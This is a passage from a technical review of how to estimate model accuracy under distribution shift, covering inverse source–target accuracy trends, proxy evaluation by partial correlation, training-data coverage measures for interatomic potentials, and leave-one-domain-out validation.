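The trend was hard to see when Teney and colleagues plotted only the classifiers trained for ten passes and combined all ten networks. The models formed a vertical band, with similar source accuracy and very different target accuracy. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies overlooked inverse relations for this reason, and that studies can't find them if they keep only the models with the highest source accuracy.

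They attribute the inverse relation to spurious features, which predict the label in the source data but mislead in the target data. They prove for a simple linear regression that adding such a feature can lower source error and raise target error. They found inverse relations of varying strength on four of five other datasets, but say it is hard to estimate how common such relations are.

Wrong labels can have a similar effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region partly predicted the label. When they added label noise with probability 0.5 and trained until the models fitted every training label, source and target accuracy were inversely related. The relation was positive without the noise, and positive but weaker when early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller size kept the models from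 fitting all the noisy labels.

To fit a wrong label, a model has to use features that have nothing to do with the correct answer. Each may have only a small weight and do little damage on source data. But if a shift moves many of these features at once, their small effects can add up and change the model's answer. Collecting more data of the same quality also adds wrong labels. In simulations with noisy labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger training sets raised source accuracy and lowered target accuracy.

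An evaluator can look for part of this problem in the source data. Experts can relabel a sample to estimate how many labels are wrong, and the evaluator can check whether the model has memorised the wrong ones. Chest X-ray labels that a program extracts from written reports are an obvious candidate for this check. However, the source data don't show whether the irrelevant features will shift in the target data.

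### Reversals inside a positive trend

Even when models' source and target accuracy are positively correlated overall, the correlation may be negative on many of the target inputs. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding such inputs. Starting from a table of which models classify which target examples correctly, OODSelect gives each example a weight between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the weights by gradient descent until accuracy on the selected examples correlates as negatively as possible with source accuracy.

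In their largest reversal, the task was to decide whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormal finding. They trained 1,800 models on four collections of X-rays and used a fifth collection as the target. The correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 target images, but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total.

These numbers are compatible because large gains on the remaining images can outweigh small losses on the majority. Suppose the strongest model is 2 points less accurate than the weakest on 77% of the images and 20 points more accurate on the other 23%. Its overall accuracy is still about 3 points higher. A hospital whose patients resemble the larger group would do better with the weakest model.

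The reversed subset reached about half of the examples in a collection of online comments, but only 6% in PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Salaudeen and colleagues chose the examples with one set of models and measured the correlation with another, so the reversal doesn't depend on the specific models used to find it. It weakened but persisted when the two sets of models had different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The most often misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so ordinary difficulty doesn't explain the reversal. Picking the target images farthest from the source images in an embedding also failed to find the reversals.

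The method uses target labels to search for the least favourable subset, so its results show that a reversal is possible within a familiar benchmark, but not how often one would occur in a real deployment. Vision-language models used without further training showed positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on the selected subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues don't interpret this as robustness, because such models may have seen both the source and target data in training, or neither.

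*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines a case in which where a record came from, such as a particular hospital, is associated with its label, and this association changes between the source and target data. Across five runs with different seeds, it finds no strong correlation between accuracy on the worst-performing group in the source data and the same measure in the target data. Five runs are few, and the runs' source accuracies may have been too similar to rank them. The size of the change in the association predicted target performance well, but an evaluator would have to know that size in advance.

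### Does a proxy add to held-out accuracy?

The partial correlation shows whether a proxy does more than track held-out accuracy. Let P be the proxy, S the held-out accuracy and T the target accuracy, and let r be the ordinary correlation between two of them. The correlation between P and T that remains after accounting for S is

(r_PT − r_PS · r_ST) / √((1 − r_PS²)(1 − r_ST²)).

Suppose a proxy correlates 0.90 with target accuracy and 0.95 with held-out accuracy, and held-out accuracy correlates 0.95 with target accuracy. The partial correlation between the proxy and target accuracy, controlling for held-out accuracy, is (0.90 − 0.95 × 0.95) / (1 − 0.95²), or about −0.03. The proxy therefore adds almost nothing to held-out accuracy, although its 0.90 correlation with target accuracy would look impressive by itself.

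A second proxy correlates only 0.60 with target accuracy and 0.50 with held-out accuracy. Its partial correlation with target accuracy, controlling for held-out accuracy, is 0.46. Held-out accuracy alone accounts for 90.3% of the variation in target accuracy, and adding this proxy raises the share modestly, to 92.3%. Comparing raw correlations would have favoured the first proxy, even though it is useless.

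Estimating a partial correlation precisely requires many models. With 20 independently trained models, the 95% interval around a partial correlation of −0.03 runs from about −0.47 to 0.43, too wide to rule out a useful proxy. With 1,000 models, the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.04. The calculation assumes linear relationships, so researchers should transform the accuracies, fit a curve, or apply the calculation to ranks.

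Noise in the held-out accuracy causes a different error. At 90% accuracy, a test on 1,000 images has a standard error of about one percentage point. A proxy that measures the same underlying quality may then appear to add information because it averages out some of this noise. More held-out data would also reduce this noise, so researchers should repeat the comparison with a larger held-out set.

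### Which models, which shifts and what loss

Besides models with nearly equal source accuracy, the pool should include a variety of designs, training methods and starting weights. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* that most papers proposing a measure of generalisation had tested it on few models. They trained more than 10,000 networks to examine over 40 measures, and some of the measures failed unexpectedly. Even a large pool can contain few models for a particular dataset. Of the 1,444 models that Yu and colleagues used in ODP-Bench, only 30 are for the CheXpert X-rays, and these come from two architectures with three sets of starting weights and five seeds each.

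Success on one shift does little to predict success on another, even after accounting for source accuracy. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on seven other datasets for related tasks. One model scored 86.0% on one target dataset and 49.7%, no better than guessing, on another. They then fitted a curve to predict each target accuracy from source accuracy, and correlated the prediction errors between pairs of target datasets. For the same pair, this partial correlation could be positive for one model and negative for another, and larger models showed no clearer pattern.

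An average over shifts can also hide failures. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argue for judging a measure by its worst case. They compared pairs of networks and tested whether each of 24 measures correctly predicted which network had the larger gap between training error and error on new data from the same distribution. Some measures did well on average across more than 1.6 million pairs, but for every measure there was some change to the training settings for which its prediction was always wrong.

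That test involved no distribution shift. A proxy for target accuracy has to work when both the training settings and the data change, so its evaluation should report both the average partial correlation and the lowest one across shifts and kinds of model. With many small groups, the lowest value will be poor partly by chance, so each group needs enough models for a meaningful estimate.

Correlations also don't measure how much accuracy an evaluator loses by choosing a model with a proxy. That loss is the target accuracy of the best model in the pool minus that of the model the proxy ranks first. In the 3BPA example, choosing among the six potentials by their 300 K force error gives ACE, whose error at 1,200 K is 57.4 meV/Å above the lowest in the pool. A random choice would be 227.7 meV/Å above it on average. Held-out error is therefore far better than chance for this decision, even though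 its rank correlation was only 0.43.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a loss of this kind. The researchers chose where in a network to apply a correction for spurious features by picking the setting with the best average accuracy across groups in validation data. For one version of a celebrity-face dataset, validation accuracy peaked at the first setting they tried, but test accuracy peaked at the sixth. When a minority group has only two validation examples, a long search can find a model that gets both right by luck.

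### Why checkpoints of one training run mislead

A single training run can produce hundreds of checkpoints to use as models, but many things change together during training. Accuracy rises, the loss falls, the weights grow and the model becomes more confident. Any two quantities that rise steadily have a rank correlation of 1, even if they are unrelated. Their Pearson correlation can also be high, as it is for the numbers 1 to 10 and their squares (0.97). So while target accuracy is rising steadily, its rank correlation with the number of training steps is also 1.

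Controlling for held-out accuracy only partly removes correlations that arise because two quantities both change during training, since held-out accuracy may level off while other quantities continue to drift. In the Camelyon17 experiments, target accuracy fell with further training while source accuracy barely changed. Any quantity that kept growing over that period would have had a strong negative partial correlation with target accuracy, even if it had no effect on target accuracy.

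Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, measured such a drift in the path norm, which is calculated from the sizes of the weights along all paths through a network. They trained the same image network with two standard optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the weights. After the network had fitted every training label, the path norm fell slowly with one optimiser and kept rising with the other. Test error was similar in both runs, so the sign of a correlation over late checkpoints could depend on the optimiser alone.

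A relation that holds throughout training on source data may also fail on target data. Perplexity is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) reports that, across checkpoints, perplexity on source data correlated at −0.94 with the F1 score, a measure of correct classification. On target data, the checkpoint with the best accuracy had one of the worst perplexities, because the model had become more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

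Separate training runs give better evidence than checkpoints from a single run. Researchers can compare runs at the same number of steps, or at the same held-out accuracy, and check whether the proxy still separates the robust models from the others. If the aim is to decide when to stop training, checkpoints are the right models to compare, but each run should count as one observation. Five runs with 100 checkpoints each then provide five tests of the proxy. In each test, selecting a checkpoint by the proxy should give a better model than selecting one by held-out accuracy or stopping after a fixed number of steps.

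## Can measuring the coverage of the training data show where a model will fail?

Measuring coverage can show which predictions to doubt, but not how large the errors will be, and how well it works depends heavily on how the inputs are represented. A coverage measure compares a new input with the training inputs, on the assumption that a model is more reliable where the training set contains many similar examples. Held-out accuracy can't distinguish between inputs because it is a single number for a whole dataset.

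Coverage measures need no labels, and many don't use the model. An evaluator can build one and choose a cutoff from source data alone, but needs target inputs to apply it. For an interatomic potential, these inputs are easy to generate. A chemist who has trained a potential on data from 300 K can use it to simulate the molecule at 1,600 K and compare the resulting shapes with the training set, without any DFT calculations.

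### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists call the region where they trust a model its applicability domain. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a paper on a software library for molecular data, lists 11 ways to define it. In the bounding box method, a molecule is inside the domain if each feature lies between that feature's smallest and largest values in the training data. Other methods use the convex hull of the training data, the distance to the nearest training molecules, or leverage.

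Leverage comes from linear regression, where it measures how strongly random errors in the training labels affect the prediction at x. With a single feature and n training inputs whose mean is x̄, it is

h(x) = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

Leverage therefore grows with the distance from the average training input. The nearest-neighbour distance instead looks for the closest training input. *V2Rho-FNO* (2026), which uses it for a model of electron densities, gives the formula

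d(x) = minᵢ ‖Φ(x) − Φ(xᵢ)‖,

where Φ turns an input into a vector of features. Suppose the training inputs are the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and each number is its own feature.

| New input | Between the smallest and largest training inputs? | Leverage | Distance to nearest training input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 6.5 | Yes | 0.37 | 3.5 |
| 10.5 | No | 1.05 | 0.5 |

The three measures disagree. A bounding box accepts 6.5, which is in the middle of a wide gap, and rejects 10.5, which is close to a training input. Leverage also ranks 10.5 as the most doubtful, and at 6.5 it is below the training average of 0.4. The nearest-neighbour distance flags 6.5 but is the same for 1.5 and 10.5, although 1.5 has four training inputs nearby and 10.5 has only one.

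If the true relationship is a straight line, accepting 6.5 based on its leverage is correct, because a fitted line also holds inside the gap. A more flexible model may well be wrong there. In an experiment in *Recovering from Averages* (2026), the training data for a potential contained no pairs of atoms at a certain range of distances. More training samples reduced the error at the distances that did occur, but not inside the gap.

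### Why almost everything lies outside the convex hull

A point lies in the convex hull of the training set if it is a weighted average of training points, with no negative weights. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Many researchers have treated predictions inside the hull as interpolation, which they considered safe, and predictions outside it as extrapolation.

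Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that this boundary is useless for data with more than about 100 dimensions. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless there are more than 2^(d/2)/d training points, which is about 11 trillion at d = 100. The intuition, given in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional object is near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, 99.4% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius, where few training points lie farther out to enclose a new one.

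The same happens with real images. Balestriero and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet that represents each image by 512 numbers, and tested random selections of those numbers. With ten numbers, 90% of the test images were inside the hull of a million training images. With 20 numbers the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. The test images came from the same process as the training images, so a rule that rejects everything outside the hull would reject nearly all in-distribution data. This can happen even if the data vary in only one way, because a curve that bends through 100 dimensions has a 100-dimensional hull.

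Test points also tend to fall outside the training hull in molecular data, even though physical symmetries and realistic simulations leave atoms less freedom than pixels. Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, tested this on water and ice, six solid elements, and a cluster of 13 gold atoms. They described each atom's environment by a long vector and kept only its first few principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. Every test environment was inside the hull with two components, but almost all were outside with 10 to 20, even for the gold cluster, which never rearranged during the simulations.

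The potentials still predicted well. Zeni and colleagues also checked whether an accurate potential might in fact be interpolating because it ignores most of the dimensions. A linear potential reached its best accuracy only when it used enough components to put most test environments outside the convex hull of the training data. So a two-dimensional plot in which the test data fall among the training data is poor evidence that a model is interpolating.

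### Density instead of a boundary

Zeni and colleagues propose that a potential is accurate where the training data are dense, whether or not the point is inside the hull. They estimate the density at a test point from its k nearest training points:

ρ = (k − 1) / (M · V),

where M is the size of the training set and V is the volume of the sphere that reaches the k-th neighbour. The method chooses k separately for each point. With M = 1,000 and k = 11, a sphere of volume 0.1 gives a density of 0.1, and a sphere of volume 10 gives 0.001.

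For the six elements and the gold cluster, the average force error rose as the density fell. The gold test involved a real distribution shift, because Zeni and colleagues trained each potential at one temperature and tested it at four others. However, they averaged the errors within bands of similar density, so their results don't show how much individual errors vary. They also found that the relation between density and error depends on the system, the model and the representation.

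*A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turns density into a yes-or-no test for models of materials. The method places a small bump, or kernel, on each training point and adds up the bumps to estimate the density of the training data anywhere. The dissimilarity score is 1 minus the ratio of the density at the new point to the highest density at any training point. It is 0 at the densest training point and 1 beyond the reach of every bump. To choose a cutoff, the method leaves out clusters of training data and checks at which scores the model does no better than always guessing the mean.

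Schultz and colleagues tried this on five datasets with four types of model each. The dissimilarity score carried some information about individual errors in all 20 combinations, but in seven of them the cutoff with the best F1 score accepted essentially every point. The results look much better for groups of points, with perfect separation in 16 of the 20 combinations, but the groups were formed using the dissimilarity score itself. Schultz and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing the cutoff to maximise F1 can overfit.

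Two other papers use the method. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) sets density cutoffs for models of 33 properties. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) applies it to the energy needed to remove an electron from a surface. In that study, the test correctly rejected 9.4% of the points and wrongly accepted 0.64%.

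### The information entropy of a training set

Schwalbe-Koda, Hamel and colleagues (2025), in *Model-free estimation of completeness, uncertainties, and outliers in atomistic machine learning*, measure coverage with information entropy. They describe each atom by the distances to its neighbours and the distances among those neighbours. They then compare two environments with a kernel K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2h²), which is 1 if the environments are identical and close to 0 if they are very different. The bandwidth h determines how similar two environments must be to count as alike. The entropy of a training set with n environments is

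H = −(1/n) Σᵢ log[(1/n) Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)].

H is 0 when all environments are the same and log n when they are all completely different. With h = 1, H is 1.04 for the training inputs 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, compared with a maximum of log 5 = 1.61. The set contains about as much information as 2.8 completely distinct inputs, since e^1.04 ≈ 2.8.

For a new environment y, the differential entropy is

δH(y) = −log Σᵢ K(y, xᵢ).

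A positive δH marks y as novel. In the example, the kernels add up to 2.41 at 1.5, 0.0044 at 6.5 and 0.88 at 10.5, which gives δH values of −0.88, 5.42 and 0.125. So 6.5 is clearly novel, and 10.5 is only just novel. Unlike the nearest-neighbour distance, δH also separates 10.5 from 1.5.

Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues first used H to test whether a training set is complete. They define the information gap as the amount H would still rise with unlimited samples from the same process. For small molecules in the rMD17 benchmark, the gap correlated at 0.89 with the force errors of MACE, a widely used neural potential. Computing the gap requires no target data, but the test snapshots came from the same simulations as the training data, so an evaluator could have measured the errors directly on held-out snapshots.

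A second test involved a shift in temperature. Other researchers had trained potentials for individual transition metals at a quarter of the melting temperature and tested them on the hot solid and the melt. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues computed the share of hot environments with δH ≤ 0, which they call the overlap. The overlap correlated at −0.85 with the increase in error. For zirconium, hafnium and chromium, the overlap was about 50% in the hot solid and nearly zero in the melt, where their potentials had the largest increases in error. Technetium's overlap was 79% even in the melt, and its potential transferred well.

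### How closely distance tracks error

The correlations are weaker for predicting which individual structures a potential will get wrong. Du, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Origins of Universal Machine Learning Force-Field Errors in Multicomponent Materials*, computed reference energies, forces and stresses for 7,599 materials that mix many elements. They measured how far each structure's atoms were from the nearest training environments with the same central element, and compared this distance with the errors of nine general-purpose potentials. The rank correlation was between 0.34 and 0.50 for forces and between 0.31 and 0.42 for stresses. For energies it was between −0.12 and 0.11, so distance from the training data was almost unrelated to the size of the energy error.

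Force error increases with distance from the training data strongly enough for distance to be useful in setting priorities. Depending on the potential, the median force error was 1.6 to 2.5 times as large in the most distant quarter of structures as in the closest quarter. But errors varied widely at any given distance, and Du and colleagues conclude that coverage alone does not determine accuracy.

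Coverage seems to predict failure best for the inputs that the training data covers least. In *Foundation interatomic potentials capture structural disorder in metallic glasses* (2026), the four structures with the lowest density scores had force errors about twice those of typical in-distribution structures. Among structures within the range of the training data, error depended mostly on the type of configuration and less on the density score.

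A structure's average score can also be high when one of its atoms is badly covered. Willimetz and Grajciar (2025), in *A Simple and Scalable Kernel Density Approach for Reliable Uncertainty Quantification*, simulated six platinum atoms on a thin layer of silica, using a potential whose training set contained few surfaces. When the potential began to extrapolate, the lowest score of any atom fell almost to zero while the average stayed near 1. On rMD17, their density score had the same rank correlation with force error as the disagreement among five separately trained potentials, and it took less computation.

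### Results depend on the representation

Every distance depends on the features used to compute it. Du and colleagues compared structures by how unevenly each atom's neighbours are spaced. By this measure, the structures with the largest errors overlapped more with OMat24, a large training set, than those with the smallest errors did (0.84 against 0.57). An evaluator who used only this feature would have wrongly expected the model to do better on the high-error structures.

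Physical knowledge can help in choosing a feature. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Density diversity in training data governs thermodynamic transferability*, found that potentials fail at physical densities outside those in their training data. They recommend measuring coverage by the coordination number, the count of an atom's close neighbours. This number varies more with a fluid's density than with its temperature, so adding simulations at new densities would extend coverage more than adding hotter ones at the same density.

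Features learned by a model can be better or worse than features chosen by hand. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (2026) tested a distance score on seven datasets. With one combination of embedding and reference data, the score's rank correlation with the error was negative on three of them. A more expressive embedding and a larger reference set improved the correlation mainly when used together.

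An embedding may also lack the information that a coverage measure needs. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) trained networks to predict properties of crystals after removing a group, such as all nitrides or all cubic crystals, from the training data. They then tested whether 15 distance, density and related scores could distinguish the missing group from ordinary test crystals in the networks' embeddings. Across 264 combinations of network, property and group, the best score had a mean AUC of 0.531, barely above guessing.

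To find out why, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng trained classifiers on labelled examples to identify members of the missing group. The mean AUC was about 0.60 for networks that predict refractive index or stiffness under shear, so those networks' embeddings contained a signal that the 15 scores mostly did not detect. For the other three properties, the classifiers did no better than chance, even when the two groups differed substantially in chemical composition. The researchers suggest that a network can predict some properties from coarse features, such as average bond stiffness, and discard the details that would identify a new kind of crystal.

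However, a score that detects a new group doesn't necessarily detect errors. In 111 of the 264 combinations, the network was no less accurate on the missing group, so an undetected shift did no harm on average. In the other 153, the scores worked better where the error increased more, and the size of the increase accounted for 45% of the variation in the best score's AUC. An evaluator can't use this relation to decide in advance whether a score will work, because calculating the increase in error requires target labels.

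### Coverage ignores what the model has learned

A coverage measure that uses only the data has the same value for every model trained on that data, so it can't rank those models. For example, ACE and BOBOP both learned from the 300 K snapshots of 3BPA. The coverage at 1,200 K is the same for both, but ACE's force error there is 58% larger. *A Hybrid Gaussian Process-Extreme Gradient Boosting Machine Learning Framework* (2026) compares two engineering models that predict how much imperfections weaken thin domes. The study sorted the data into fifths by distance to the nearest neighbour. In the sparsest fifth, one model's errors stayed mostly within its usual range, while the other had a less favourable pattern of errors.

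Distance from the training data also doesn't show whether atoms are closer together or farther apart than usual, which affects the error. Du and colleagues compared pairs of atoms that were closer together than is typical in the training data with pairs that were farther apart by the same amount. Force errors were 1.81 to 1.95 times as large for the compressed pairs. This may be because the force predicted by the potentials changes much more steeply with distance when atoms are pushed together.

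A coverage measure's independence from the model can also be an advantage. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues examined a simulation of 32.5 million tantalum atoms in which 13% of the environments had a positive δH. The simulation had produced disordered regions that never appeared when they ran it with the reference potential. They think the model assigned too low an energy to these disordered arrangements. A check of the forces alone would have missed this failure, because the force errors in the environments with positive δH were no larger than elsewhere.

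### What networks predict far from the data

Coverage would be more useful for predicting failure if we knew how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best prediction a model could make without using the input. For a classifier, that is the share of each class in the training set, and for a model trained on squared error, it is the average label. The pattern held on average across eight datasets of images and text, but not for some inputs, such as those deliberately altered to fool the network.

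Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to how signals pass through a network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a fixed vector, the bias. Training aligns the weights with the patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. When Kang and colleagues set the signal to zero in a late layer, the output was close to the best constant answer.

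A network's drift towards a constant answer on unfamiliar inputs is safe if that answer is cautious. Kang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the reward for each possible answer, with +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class gives an average reward of 0.1 − 4 × 0.9 = −3.5, so the best constant answer is to abstain. A network that drifts towards this answer will therefore tend to abstain on unfamiliar inputs.

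The same design can fail when the classes are unequal. Under these rewards, always naming one class is better than abstaining if that class makes up more than 80% of the training data. In the NIH X-rays, 98.8% of the images show no pneumonia, so the best constant choice is to declare every patient free of it, for an average reward of 0.94. A network trained on these images might then confidently report no pneumonia on unfamiliar X-rays. At Mount Sinai, where 34% of the images show pneumonia, the best constant choice would be to abstain.

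A constant prediction would be dangerous in an interatomic potential. If the predicted energy levelled off as two atoms came too close, the predicted force between them would vanish where the real repulsion is strongest, and the atoms could collapse into each other. An evaluator also can't rely on the drift toward a constant to reveal unfamiliar materials. If the network's signals shrank for these materials, the length of the embedding vector should identify them, but in tests by Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, vector length had a mean AUC of 0.500, no better than chance.

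### From a flag to an error estimate

Neither a distance nor a density is measured in units of error. In the earlier example of the two worlds, the nearest-neighbour distance at x = 2 is 1 in both worlds, but the error there is 0 in one and 2 in the other.

Converting a score into an expected error requires examples with known errors. Willimetz and Grajciar compared their density score with the errors of a model that predicts a magnetic property of aluminium atoms in three zeolites, which are porous minerals. The average scores were 0.81, 0.68 and 0.24, and the average errors were 0.60, 0.72 and 1.86 parts per million. The error rose as the score fell, but three materials are too few to fit a curve. They suggest treating scores below 0.5 as a sign of extrapolation, and say the method needs calibration to give a quantitative uncertainty. An evaluator could calibrate it on held-out source data,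 but such data contain few examples with low scores, where an error estimate matters most.

A more modest use of coverage is to mark where the held-out error still applies. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) does this for maps that a model fills in from scattered measurements. The method measures how much the test points differ from the training points during cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves in turn as the test set. It then accepts only the parts of the map that differ from the training data no more than those test points did. When the map extended far beyond the measured region, cross-validation overestimated its overall accuracy, but the estimate was closer to the truth within the accepted area.

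## Can parts of the training set stand in for a new domain?

Parts of the training set can stand in for a new domain if the new domain differs from the training data in much the same way as those parts differ from one another. An evaluator can withhold a group of examples and retrain the model, reweight held-out data towards the subgroup with the highest error, or alter held-out inputs to imitate a shift. All three methods use labelled data, so they give an error rate, whereas a coverage measure gives only a distance or a density. The evaluator must still assume the error in the new domain will be similar.

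### Withholding a group and retraining

Developers often use withheld domains to choose hyperparameters, which are settings they fix before training, such as the size of each weight update. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe this procedure as leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. With data from hospitals A, B and C, it works as follows:

1. Pick one combination of settings.
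2. Train a model on A and B and measure its accuracy on C. Then do the same with B withheld, and with A withheld.
3. Average the three accuracies.
4. Repeat this for every other combination, and choose the one with the highest average.
5. Train a final model on all three hospitals with the chosen settings.

This takes kd + 1 training runs for k combinations and d domains, or 61 for 20 combinations and three hospitals. Ordinary validation, which pools held-out examples from all the hospitals, takes only 20. An evaluator who has already chosen one combination needs three extra runs to test it.

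The result applies to the training method, not to the final model. Each test model learns from two hospitals instead of three, so its error may be higher than the final model's. Retraining can also change how a model behaves under a shift, as it did for the 50 ImageNet networks that differed only in their random seeds.

If the data have no obvious domains, the evaluator has to create groups. For materials, Meredig and colleagues proposed leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation in 2018. *The Materials Simulation Toolkit for Machine Learning (MAST-ML)* (2019) implements a version that first sorts the data into clusters, for example with K-means. K-means assigns each material to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its materials, and repeats. Each cluster then serves once as the test set, which takes K training runs.

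A random split is often too easy a test for models trained on materials data. *Citrine Informatics* (2026), a description of a commercial materials platform, explains that scientists tend to measure many small variations on a few successful materials. A random split puts variations on the same material in both the training and test sets, so it can overestimate how well a model will do in a search for new materials.

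Clusters can differ greatly in size, which makes the results harder to interpret. *Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation* (2022) gives the example of a cluster that contains 90% of the data. Withholding it leaves only 10% for training, so a poor score may simply reflect a lack of training data. An evaluator can check this by training another model on a random 10% of the full dataset and testing it on the rest.

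An evaluator can also group the data by other variables. *Big-Data Science in Porous Materials* (2020) describes a method by Xiong and colleagues that withholds a range of values of the property being predicted, such as the highest. It also describes scaffold splits, which separate molecules by their two-dimensional framework. For data collected over several years, the evaluator can train on the early years and test on the later ones.

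The withheld group determines which kind of shift the test covers. *REVELIO* (2025) presents models that estimate a person's task load during activities such as driving and video games. Withholding some people tests whether a model works for new people, but its training data still includes every activity. When the researchers withheld all the driving data, the AUC on driving fell to 0.41, which is worse than guessing. Training on several activities significantly outperformed training on the best single activity in only one of eight comparisons.

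### DomainBed and the choice of validation data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also built DomainBed, a software testbed that compares training algorithms on collections of images from several domains. They hid one domain at a time as the target and trained 45,900 networks, using nine algorithms on seven collections. They chose each algorithm's hyperparameters in three ways: by accuracy on pooled held-out data from the source domains, by leave-one-domain-out validation, and by accuracy on held-out data from the target. An evaluator without target data can't use the third method, but it shows how much better the hyperparameters could have been.

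The table gives the average target accuracy (%) for four of the algorithms. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training on the pooled data. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every source domain. CORAL and MMD push the features to have similar distributions across domains.

| Algorithm | Pooled source data | Leave one source domain out | Target data |
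|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

CORAL is the best of the nine algorithms with pooled source data, and MMD is the best with the other two methods. IRM ranks eighth with pooled source data and second with target data. Its rise comes from one collection, Colored MNIST, in which the relation between a digit's colour and its label changes between domains. IRM's accuracy there rises from 51.8% to 70.2%. On the other six collections, ERM is more accurate than IRM even with target data, averaging 70.7% against 69.0%.

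Under all three methods, no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point on average. Researchers who chose a new algorithm's hyperparameters with target data but ERM's with source data could therefore report a gain that came only from the difference in validation data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes an algorithm also specify how to choose its hyperparameters.

Leave-one-domain-out validation led to worse settings than pooled validation, even though it looks more like the real task. For ERM the difference was 3.2 points, but most of this came from Colored MNIST, and the average across the other six collections was only 0.8 points. If colour predicts the label in the same way in both source domains and in the opposite way in the target, a model that relies on colour will score well on whichever source domain is withheld.

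### Later tests of withheld domains

A more careful rule for using withheld domains has not clearly helped. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) started with 64 combinations of settings and kept the 16 with the highest pooled held-out accuracy. The rule then scored each of the 16 by its average accuracy on withheld source domains minus the standard deviation across those domains, and picked the one with the highest score. Zaveri designed the rule on two image collections, then tested it unchanged on 14 target domains from two others.

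The rule raised target accuracy by an average of 0.10 percentage points over pooled validation alone, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to 0.96. It did better on five targets and worse on nine, even though for all 14 targets the settings it chose scored better on withheld source domains than those chosen by pooled validation alone.

Zaveri compared both kinds of validation with the target accuracy of all 64 combinations on the two collections used to design the rule, and the results depended heavily on the data. On Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in four visual styles, the rank correlation with target accuracy was 0.98 for the average accuracy on withheld domains and 0.94 for pooled validation. On VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.81, respectively. Across both collections, choosing by withheld domains gave an accuracy 2.06 points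 below that of the best combination, and choosing by pooled validation gave one 0.94 points below.

Zaveri suggests three possible reasons: the differences among the source domains may not match the shift to the target, each test model trains on one domain fewer than the final model, and the measured accuracies are noisy. The experiments don't separate these causes, and this part of the study used only one pretrained network with short training.

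Pretraining causes another problem, because a withheld domain may resemble data the network was pretrained on. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) splits DomainBed data by how well it aligns with a model's pretraining. One of the best methods, CLIPood, scored 84.7% on the well-aligned data and 57.1% on the rest. Some of the poorly aligned images may also be harder for other reasons, but a good score on a withheld domain is weak evidence of generalisation if the pretraining data contained similar images.

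### Reweighting held-out data towards the worst subgroup

An evaluator who can't retrain the model can estimate how much its error would rise if the mix of cases changed. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, calculate the highest average loss in any subgroup that makes up at least a share α of the data. They define subgroups by a set of attributes Z, such as age and race. If μ(Z) is the model's average loss on cases with attributes Z, the worst-case loss is

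W_α = min over η of { η + (1/α) · E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)] }.

E is the average over the data, and η is a threshold chosen to make the result as small as possible. The result, called the conditional value-at-risk in finance, is the average loss over the worst fraction α of the data.

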